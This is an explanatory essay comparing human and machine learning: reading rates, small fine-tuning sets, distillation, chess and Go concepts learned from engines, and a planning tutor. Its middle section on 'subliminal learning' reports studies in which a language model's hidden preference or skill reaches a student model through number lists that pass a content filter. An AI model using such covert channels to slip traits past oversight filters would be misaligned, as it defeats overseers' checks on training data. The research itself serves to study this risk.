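People could not read that much text anyway. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so ten trillion tokens is about 7.5 trillion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 57,000 years without a break. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* gives 300 words a minute as the long-accepted average for silent reading, and at that rate it would take about 48,000 years.

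Pope's argument that people are short of training data leads to an even larger number. The Chinchilla research found that the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, a brain should train on 2,000 trillion tokens, which would take some 11 million years to read. But this ratio is meant for dividing a computing budget, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it only for that purpose, so it doesn't show how much data a brain needs.

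Pope's conclusion could still be right in a weaker sense. If brains followed the scaling law, nearly all their remaining avoidable error would come from limited data, so more data would help, but the gain would be small. With the corrected constants, doubling a lifetime's language would cut that error by 22 percent, and halving the error would take almost seven lifetimes' worth of language.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that human thought and action are limited to about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The eye's cone cells can transmit more than a billion bits a second.

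Meister argues that perception is about as slow as movement, so slow fingers alone would not explain the low rate, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube before covering their eyes and solving it. One record-holder took in the cube's arrangement, about 65 bits of information, in 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits a second.

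*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure covers only information that changes the outcome of a task, so pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing. This is partly why the figure is low. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But Sauerbrei finds the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories, which matter most for teaching mathematics or law.

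The rate also varies with the task. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that people process more information per second when a tracking task is harder. Zheng and Meister themselves list 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. Ten bits a second is therefore better treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate than as a fixed limit, but even a rate several times higher would make little difference to the comparison. A person who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. At about 4 bits per token, that is about 8 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of ten trillion.

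The brain may also learn from sensory input that never reaches awareness, though Zheng and Meister doubt that this adds much. They discuss kittens raised in surroundings painted with vertical stripes. Part of the kittens' visual cortex reorganised, but it learned only that lines fell within a range of about 40 degrees out of a possible 180, which is about two bits of information. This example is narrow, and a child who picks up grammar without noticing presumably absorbs far more.

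The brain has plenty of room to store more. Zheng and Meister put the upper limit on what its synapses could store at 50 terabytes, though they consider this a vast overestimate. So the LessWrong commenter may be right that a brain could hold many of a superintelligence's skills. But filling 50 terabytes at 10 bits a second would take about 1.3 million years. Pope's patterns of light and vibration would not remove this limit on speed, because the senses already deliver far more information than a person can use. To help, such a code would have to make each bit more useful than ordinary text does.

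### What a small dataset can do

Some machine training uses much less material. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a language model on s1K, a set of 1,000 problems with worked solutions written by a stronger model. The set contains 4.7 million tokens, which would take a person about 235 hours to read, or six weeks of full-time work. The model went through it five times, which would take a person about seven months, plus the time needed to understand the mathematics.

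The training took only 26 minutes on 16 specialised chips and raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for secondary-school students, from 26.7 to 50 percent.

The researchers selected most of the problems from a pool of about 59,000. They removed badly formatted problems and any that either of two models could solve. They then drew from many subjects, favouring problems with long solutions. To test whether this selection mattered, they also trained the model on 1,000 problems picked at random and on the entire pool.

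| Training set | Approximate reading time | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected problems | 235 hours | 50.0% |
| 1,000 random problems | 180 hours | 36.7% |
| All 59,000 problems | 10,600 hours | 53.3% |

The times for the random set and the full pool are estimates based on an average solution of 3,600 tokens. Reading the whole pool would take a person five years of full-time work, and training on it gave the model only a tiny benefit over the selected thousand. The competition has only 30 problems, so the three scores correspond to 15, 11 and 16 correct answers. On two larger tests, the model again scored higher with the selected set than with the random one, by 2.4 and 5.6 percentage points, and about as well as with the full pool.

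We can't infer that 235 hours of reading would do the same for a person. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model learned to reason during pretraining on trillions of tokens, and that the thousand examples only activated this ability. An adult who has studied mathematics for years might have a similar unused ability, but someone who has never learned algebra probably doesn't. Someone would also need to check the solutions before giving them to students, because an automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of them correct.

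The researchers' method of choosing problems is easier to transfer to people than the problems themselves. Any learner saves time by skipping what they can already do, and a tutor can find out what that is by asking. People can't use methods that require trillions of tokens or thousands of attempts at each problem, but they might be able to use ones that rely on choosing a few good examples.

People learn from less data than machines do, but good choices about what to explore seem unlikely to explain most of that advantage. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples well can need far fewer of them, and Gwern considers whether this is why children learn from so little. But children often watch the same video hundreds of times or explore a game almost at random, and still learn quickly. Their choices probably leave room for improvement, so a teacher who chose better examples might help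 them learn even faster.

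## Distillation: training a student on a teacher's outputs

Like choosing good examples, distillation is a way to get more out of a short period of study. It gives the student the full output of a network that has already learned the task, which is more informative than the correct answer alone. The LessWrong commenter named distillation as the way to move "iq structures" from one brain to another, so the proposal depends on what a student can learn from a teacher's outputs.

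### The original method

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), although Rich Caruana and collaborators had already compressed groups of networks into single ones. Engineers could improve accuracy by training many networks on the same data and averaging their predictions, but running all of them for every user took a lot of computation. Hinton and colleagues wanted one small network that behaved like the whole group.

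Hinton, Vinyals and Dean thought distillation had been held back because people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a network of a different shape could have the same knowledge. If the knowledge is instead the mapping from inputs to outputs, a student can learn it without copying any parameters. This is also why distillation looks more promising for people than most machine methods.

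A network that classifies pictures gives each possible answer a score and then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score for answer i, and the sum runs over all the answers. T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a teacher network sees a picture of a BMW:

| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
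|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

An ordinary label identifies a picture only as a BMW. The teacher's output also indicates that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which can help the student classify vehicles it wasn't trained on.

The loss shows the difference. Imagine one student that gives the same scores as the teacher, and another that swaps the wrong answers, so that carrot gets 2 and garbage truck gets 0. With the label alone, both have a loss of −ln 0.87, or about 0.14, and training has no reason to prefer either. In distillation the loss is −Σ p_i ln q_i, where p_i is the teacher's probability and q_i the student's. At temperature 2 this comes to 0.83 for the student that agrees with the teacher and 0.99 for the one that thinks BMWs resemble carrots. (The loss can't reach zero, because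 the teacher's own answer is spread over several options.)

The temperature matters because a well-trained teacher often gives nearly all the probability to one answer. It might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The ratios show which 2s look like which other digits, but at temperature 1 the probabilities are too small to have much effect on the loss. Raising the temperature increases their effect. The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to 1 afterwards. When the correct labels are available, adding a small amount of the ordinary loss on those labels also helps.

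Hinton and colleagues tried distillation on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at temperature 20, it made 74. The large network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, and the student got much of the benefit without seeing any shifted images. In speech recognition, averaging ten networks improved accuracy over a single network, and one student kept more than 80 percent of that improvement.

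### Written reasoning and graded attempts

To make a language model reason better, a developer can fine-tune it on solutions written by a stronger model, without using the stronger model's probabilities. The s1 experiment did this with a thousand mathematics problems. The method takes few resources and requires only text, but the text covers only positions that the teacher reached. A weaker student soon makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, and then has to continue from a position its training never covered.

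Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely contain the positions novices face. The alternative is a teacher that grades each of the student's own moves from "blunder" to "brilliant". In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher, without writing anything, computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. One version gives every token this reward:

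reward = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student wrote a wrong number with probability 0.3 and the teacher gives that number a probability of 0.003, the reward is −4.6. A step that the student gave 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.9 earns +0.4. Rewarding each step is far more informative than giving a single reward for the whole attempt. Fu, Huang and colleagues list recent language models, including Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, whose developers report using this method or a similar one.

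The teacher can be the same model as the student instead of a bigger one. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, a model attempts a problem, then is given the correct solution and grades its attempt token by token. A person checking homework against an answer key does something similar.

A stronger teacher isn't always better. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared several teachers for one small student and found that a large gap between teacher and student could turn the teacher's grades into noise. A teacher that was easy to imitate didn't guarantee a good result either. The best teacher's reasoning was "both advanced and bridgeable" for the student, and its grades separated the student's correct attempts from the incorrect ones. People who hope to learn directly from a superintelligence may face the same problem, since its grades could be accurate and still be useless to them.

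### What student and teacher must share

Distillation, as Hinton and colleagues described it, requires only that the teacher and student networks accept the same inputs and have the same set of possible answers. But a 2025 finding suggested that some traits transfer only between closely related networks.

A student model can pick up a teacher's preference from outputs that never mention it, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter instructs a language model, the teacher, to love cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. The experimenter then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal,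 the student often answers "cat". The preference did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point, and a tiny network shows how that can work. It has one hidden unit with a value of 1, which feeds two outputs, a number score and a cat score, each through a connection of strength 1. Both scores therefore start at 1. Suppose training the teacher to love cats raises its hidden unit to 1.2, so both of its scores become 1.2. A student with the teacher's original values then trains on the teacher's number score alone. Gradient descent raises the student's hidden unit and number connection together until each is about 1.095, since 1.095 × 1.095 = 1.2. The student's cat score also rises to 1.095, almost half of the teacher's increase, though the student never trained on cats.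 If a student gave the same answers at the start but used separate hidden units for numbers and cats, training on numbers would leave its cat score at 1.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) support this kind of explanation in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If the number lists carried meaningful associations, such as a cat lover choosing nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the transfer grew 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times in another. They conclude that the signal depends on accidental structure in the parameters, and that the student must therefore start from the same parameters as the teacher. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the teacher and student always had the same noise.

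Nief and colleagues argued that the whole effect was an artefact of the fine-tuning method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions of change it can make. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended heavily on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when tested with the standing instructions used in training and in 13 percent without them, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model.

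Later experiments cast doubt on the artefact claim. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, or step size, at every rank. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, tuned the rate separately for each rank and found transfer even at the lowest. Training all the parameters also produced transfer, but it took up to a million examples. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, compared the methods with less data. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with the most restricted add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose parameters could all change. The researchers tentatively suggest that restrictions push the student towards simple solutions, and that a general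 preference for cats may be a simpler way to match the lists than learning their quirks one by one.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether a shared start is necessary, using small language models that differed in controlled ways. They compared each student with control students trained on number lists from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
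|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

So the student and teacher don't have to share a starting point, but the effect is usually tiny when they don't. This fits the account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), in which the student copies a direction in the teacher's internal activity that is partly specific to that model.

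Tang and colleagues got a different result with on-policy distillation, where transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student shared a model. In this method, the student sees the teacher's probability for every possible word, including "bear", even if that word never appears in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from one model to a larger related model. Much of what transferred between different models was therefore ordinary information about bears, contained in the probabilities, where a filter on the text couldn't catch it.

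The work most relevant to human ability concerns the transfer of skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 95.2 percent. Fine-tuning a copy of the original model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the copy's accuracy to 59.8 percent. They also tested a skill the student entirely lacked, predicting the outputs of a small random network. When a student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, its predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92 percent for the teacher's. A student trained only on the words the teacher wrote learned only the format of the answers.

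People probably can't absorb much of a skill by reading whatever an expert happens to write. In these experiments, the student was a copy of the teacher's base model. Two human brains develop along the same broad plan but don't share synaptic strengths, and a person has even less in common with a language model. Nobody has tested people for subliminal learning, but judging by the results between unrelated networks, which were at least all language models trained by gradient descent, the effect should be very weak or absent in people. Even when teacher and student started out identical, as they always did in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), some other trait increased more than the teacher's own in 75 percent of evaluations. For example, a teacher's preference for emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

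People can still pick up more than a teacher intends, but they do so through the meaning of what the teacher says. Feng and colleagues mention a variant in which the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers. Preferences did pass between different models in that variant, but on closer inspection, human readers could often spot traces of the preference in the text.

### Human counterparts

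Demonstration is the teaching method most like an ordinary label. An apprentice who watches a carpenter cut a joint sees the right action in one situation, but not the reasons for it or the alternatives the carpenter rejected.

Worked examples show students the steps of a solution, as a model's written reasoning does. In algebra experiments that John Sweller and Graham Cooper published in 1985, some students solved pairs of similar problems, while others studied a worked solution to the first problem in each pair and solved only the second. Those who studied the solutions were faster and made fewer errors on later problems of the same type, but had no advantage on problems of a different type. Later experiments by Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and others found that this benefit shrinks as students become more skilled, and that skilled students can learn more by solving problems.

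How students use an example also matters. Michelene Chi and colleagues found that the students who learned most from worked physics problems explained to themselves why each step followed. The researchers later prompted schoolchildren to explain a biology text to themselves, and these children learned more than others who read it twice. Fine-tuning has no real equivalent, because a network makes the same kind of adjustment whether or not a step makes sense.

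An expert who thinks aloud can explain what a tidy solution leaves out, such as why a method that looked promising failed. Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown used something like this in the 1980s to teach reading. A teacher asked questions about a passage, summarised it and clarified it aloud. Pupils with poor comprehension gradually took over the role, and the teacher corrected them. Their comprehension improved considerably, but because they were also corrected, it is hard to know how much the thinking aloud contributed. Experts who think aloud also leave out steps they no longer notice, which a beginner may need most.

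An expert who thinks aloud might convey some of the information that small probabilities carry in distillation. A doctor can tell a trainee, "Probably flu, possibly pneumonia, and I'd be amazed if it were malaria." But a doctor can give perhaps three or four such rough estimates. The teacher models in the experiments by Tang and colleagues gave a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens at every position in the text.

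Corrected attempts closely resemble on-policy distillation. Chess websites already colour-code each of a player's moves according to an engine's judgement, and a violin teacher who stops a pupil at a bad bow stroke is also responding to what the pupil did. The main difference is how much correction the learner can use. A network can take a separate correction for every token of every attempt, but a person corrected after every word of an essay would lose track of the argument. People partly make up for this because they can learn from an explanation. Being told "You keep assuming the triangle is isosceles" may prevent a dozen future errors, whereas a score of −4.6 on one token fixes very little by itself.

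### A simulated school

*How Machine (Deep) Learning Helps Us Understand Human Learning* (Maliar, 2019) used distillation as a model of schooling. One small network, the teacher, learned to recognise handwritten digits from up to 3,500 images. Another network then trained on 500 different images, either with the correct labels or with the teacher's probabilities.

Students learned faster from the teacher than from the labels, provided that Maliar had trained the teacher in a way that discouraged overfitting. Maliar interprets this as the value of teaching "big ideas" instead of isolated facts. A teacher trained on 3,500 images helped no more than one trained on 500, much as a doctorate in topology may not help someone teach basic algebra. Teachers trained on only 100 images, or only on unusually difficult or easy handwriting, were worse than no teacher. Students that had seen only atypical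 handwriting gained a lot from a normal teacher.

Maliar says the results match the psychological literature remarkably well, but the match depends on what each setting stands for. Maliar uses a high learning rate to represent a high-ability student, and training on atypical digits to represent the effects of poverty and trauma. A lower learning rate mostly makes a network change more slowly, and engineers often prefer one because large steps can make training unstable, so it is a poor way to represent a less able child. The simulated students also had no language, no prior knowledge, no boredom and no reason to distrust the teacher.

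A simulation like this can show that an idea is coherent and suggest an experiment, such as comparing teachers with different levels of expertise in the same course. But we can't use it to predict the result, because it assumes that pupils learn by gradient descent from a table of probabilities.

### From slow search to fast judgement

A system can act as its own teacher if it does better with more time. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber named this method expert iteration in 2017, and DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero worked in a similar way. Suppose the network initially gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. A search then explores many continuations and spends 80 percent of its effort on the move that started at 30 percent, because the positions it leads to turn out well. Training pushes the network's initial probabilities towards the proportions from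 the search, which serve as the teacher's probabilities. The next search starts from better probabilities and gets further, and the cycle repeats.

Language models usually solve problems better when they write out their reasoning first. In *Learning from Think-Mode Advantage via On-Policy Distillation*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used that reasoning to grade direct answers, so that the student model could learn to do without it. A single line of reasoning doesn't suit every good answer, though, because two answers can reach the same result by different routes. Tutors who mark strictly by the official solution have the same problem.

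People also turn slow reasoning into fast judgement. Gordon Logan asked people to check sums such as A + 2 = C. At first they counted through the alphabet, so larger numbers took longer. After many sessions, the size of the number hardly affected how long they took, and they seemed to remember the answers. But when Logan and Stuart Klapp gave practised people new letters, those people went back to counting. A network trained by expert iteration has to do more than remember answers, because most of the positions it meets are new.

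Human experts can also do more, within limits. Maliar recounts a classic experiment in which a chess master and a novice saw a board for five seconds. The master reconstructed it far more accurately than the novice when the position came from a sensible game, but no better when the pieces were placed at random. The master's quick judgement evidently extended to unfamiliar games, but only ones built from familiar patterns.

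The comparison fails on quality control. AlphaZero's search usually chose better moves than its network did without searching, and the result of each game showed whether a change had helped. A student's careful reasoning may be wrong, and practice will make a wrong method just as automatic as a right one. An automatic habit can be hard to undo. Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider trained people to spot certain letters among others until they did so almost effortlessly. When the researchers swapped the targets and the distractors, people did worse than they had as beginners. A student could instead learn from a machine's slow search, as grandmasters and Go players have done in experiments, but most subjects have no equivalent of a chess engine that reliably finds the better move.

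### Could it pass on intelligence?

One of the 2015 experiments comes close to what the LessWrong commenter hopes for. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised most of the 3s in the test, and after the researchers corrected a single parameter that made it answer "3" too rarely, it got 98.6 percent of them right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits. So a student can learn some of how a teacher generalises, as well as the teacher's answers.

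Similarly, a child who has never seen a zebra can recognise one from the description "a horse with stripes". A good teacher passes on distinctions, methods and habits of checking that apply well beyond the examples in the lesson. Some of what makes a person intelligent may consist of such things, and to that extent the commenter's idea is reasonable.

But the digit classifier had only ten possible answers, and its teacher produced a precise probability for each. Nobody can list the outputs of a person's intelligence that way. An IQ test samples only a few of them, and a pupil who learned to reproduce a high scorer's answers might gain nothing beyond the score. Experts can't report most of what their brains compute. Networks can pass on skills through outputs that don't refer to those skills, but this works well only between near-copies of the same network.

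Even in machines, distillation does not copy the teacher's "structures", to use the commenter's word. Hinton and colleagues trained a smaller network, with a different internal arrangement, to behave much like its teacher. Similarly, a pupil could learn many of an intelligent person's skills by imitation without acquiring the brain wiring that general ability may depend on.

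## Teaching people what a machine has discovered

A machine that has surpassed the best people in its field might teach things that a pupil couldn't learn by imitating a human expert, because no person knew them. The LessWrong commenter hopes to learn such things from a superintelligence. Board games are a good place to look for this kind of teaching because programs have been stronger than the top players for years and can grade every move a person makes.

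### Concepts inside a chess program

Chess players had studied the games of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, and had noticed habits such as advancing the pawns at the edge of the board. But people who study games by eye tend to notice what they already have words for, so in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new ideas inside AlphaZero's neural network.

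They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which they described with a list of numbers called a concept vector. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version would expect to score 68 percent against the weaker one, so the difference probably involved advanced ideas. In each position, AlphaZero's search chooses one continuation and rejects others. The researchers assumed that a concept explained the choice, and computed the simplest vector that ranks the chosen continuation above the rejected ones at every step:

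minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every step t

Here z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the network's activity t moves into the chosen and rejected continuations. The product v · z is the sum of the products of matching numbers in v and z. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping this sum small leaves most of those numbers at zero.

Suppose the activity consists of only three numbers. They are (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 1, 2) in the chosen continuation, and (1, 1, 2) and then (2, 1, 3) in the rejected one. If the chosen continuation must score at least 1 point higher each time, the simplest vector is (0.5, 0, 0), so the first number accounts for the choice. Without a required margin, a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

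The method worked on concepts that players already had names for. Vectors for the presence of particular pieces satisfied the condition in 99 percent of new cases, and as few as 10 examples were often enough to find them. Vectors for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess engine, satisfied it in 76 percent.

The researchers tested whether each new concept could be taught to a weaker program, and this eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full program in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They used distillation to train the student on some of these positions, then checked whether it chose the full program's moves in the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less.

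The researchers then filtered for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original concepts. But the filter can't show that an idea is new to grandmasters, who know many ideas that rarely come up in games.

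Four grandmasters took part in the final test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first looked for the best move in puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

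| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

The totals include the study stage, so the first three players attempted 12 puzzles before it and 12 after, and the fourth attempted 16 each time. After studying, they solved 5, 3, 2 and 1 more puzzles than before. Together they improved from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52, but nearly half of the gain came from the player who had solved none before studying. The other three improved from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40.

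These numbers are small, and the study had no control group. The final puzzles differed from the first ones and may have been easier, and the players may have got used to the kind of position the researchers had selected. A group that attempted both sets without seeing AlphaZero's answers would have shown how much the teaching contributed. The scoring also treated AlphaZero's move as the only right answer, so a player could gain by learning which moves the program tends to choose, and would get no credit for an equally good alternative. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), calls the human study "preliminary" and presents it as a proof of concept.

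The players' comments are more persuasive than the scores. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which drew a pawn forward to attack it, and then brought it back. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, which let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen a few moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the calculations. That player had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the study stage and two of four afterwards.

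Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before any teaching but missed it in a later one, apparently because it seemed to let the opponent keep the extra material. In their notes on the final puzzles, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one. They may have understood the idea without trusting it enough to give up a familiar principle.

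### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data, though not from an experiment. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and other superhuman programs followed by 2017. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, describes a move in the second game that some players thought was an operator's error. Players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. According to Silver, players now think the move is reasonable.

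Silver also describes AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games. During training it rediscovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners, then replaced some of them with new ones. Professionals now study the new sequences and use them in top competitions.

To find out whether play had improved overall, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move KataGo preferred:

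decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 percent, the score is 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that created a sequence of moves not seen in any earlier game in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first departed from earlier play at move 10 scored 50.

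Decision quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Players also started to depart from known sequences earlier, even though this gets harder every year as the database grows. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so novel moves still scored lower, but by only 0.09 points.

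Players could have achieved some of this by memorising a program's moves. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large dataset of professional games, reports that after 2016 players' choices matched the program's much more often in the first 50 moves, but the increase was far smaller later in the game.

Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain all of the improvement. About 40 percent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed these. Moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply, also improved. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, yet move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50. To check novelty, they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if they had been played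 before 2016. This hardly changed the results, so players were not just repeating the programs' openings.

The result for moves that differed from KataGo's is the weakest of these, because a player could have copied another engine's choice or KataGo's second choice. The improvement after move 20 is harder to explain by copying. Players must have learned something they could apply to positions they had never seen, though it may have been a set of local patterns rather than the reasons behind them. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that people's decisions improve when they can observe a program's reasoning as well as its moves.

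Over a longer period the change looks smaller. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in the distribution of opening moves. This is consistent with the rise in quality, because the paper concentrated on the first two moves, and players can start in the usual way and still play better afterwards. But the finding makes it harder to blame AI for the recent loss of variety. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review that discusses these results, notes that the diversity of openings peaked in the early 1980s. Diversity then declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones, a change that began before superhuman programs existed.

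*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond the opening and measures how much the fate of one part of the board depends on other parts. The method adds a random stone to a position and uses KataGo to estimate how this changes the likely owner of each group of stones and each contested area. Parts that change together get a stronger link, especially if they are close to each other. The paper defines strategic tension as the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. Two parts with a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, and three parts all linked at strength 1 have a tension of 2.

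Tension over the first 200 moves of professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled above its old level. General improvement can't easily explain this, since in the researchers' sample of players of different ranks, stronger players' games had less tension than beginners' games. Modern professionals seem to leave more situations unresolved at once, as engines do.

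But the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo, when the best programs were much weaker than professionals. High tension also does not by itself indicate skill, because random moves produce even more of it. Neither this study nor the one by Shin and colleagues had a comparison group of professionals without access to AI. Still, decision quality rose so abruptly after 66 nearly flat years that learning from the programs is by far the most likely explanation for most of that improvement.

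### Computed strategies for planning

Psychologists have also computed good ways of thinking and trained people to use them, which allows experiments that assign people to different kinds of training. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which a player moves a spider through a web, three steps from the centre to the edge, and collects the reward at each stop. The rewards are hidden, and clicking to reveal one costs $1. They range from −$4 to $4 at the first step, −$8 to $8 at the second and −$48 to $48 at the third. The order of a player's clicks shows how they plan.

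The researchers treated planning itself as a reinforcement-learning problem, with clicks as actions. They calculated the value of every click from the following equation, working backwards from the end:

Q(b, c) = E[r + max Q(b′, c′)]

Here b is what the player knows so far, c is a possible click and r is the immediate cost or reward. E is the average over what the click might reveal, b′ is what the player knows afterwards and c′ is the next click. The value of a click is its immediate cost or reward plus the average value of the best next click.

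A simpler game has two routes and allows one click, which costs $1. Without information, either route is worth $0 on average. If the player checks the end of one route, half the time the value there is positive, averaging $36, and the player takes that route. Otherwise the player takes the other route, which is still worth $0 on average. Checking the end is therefore worth 0.5 × $36 − $1 = $17. Checking a first step is worth only 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so a player who clicks there earns $16.50 less on average.

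In the full game, the best strategy also begins at the far end. As soon as players find a reward of $48, they should go there without checking anything on the way. After a poor click, the tutor made people wait, longer for worse clicks, and highlighted the clicks that would have been better. Other people practised without feedback, or were told only whether they had moved the spider in the right direction.

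In the table, 0 is the expected score for choosing a route at random and 100 is the score of an optimal or nearly optimal strategy. The effect size is the difference, in standard deviations, between the group taught by the tutor and the group that only practiced.

| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves only | Practice alone | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 0.59 |
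| Larger flight-planning game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 0.44 |
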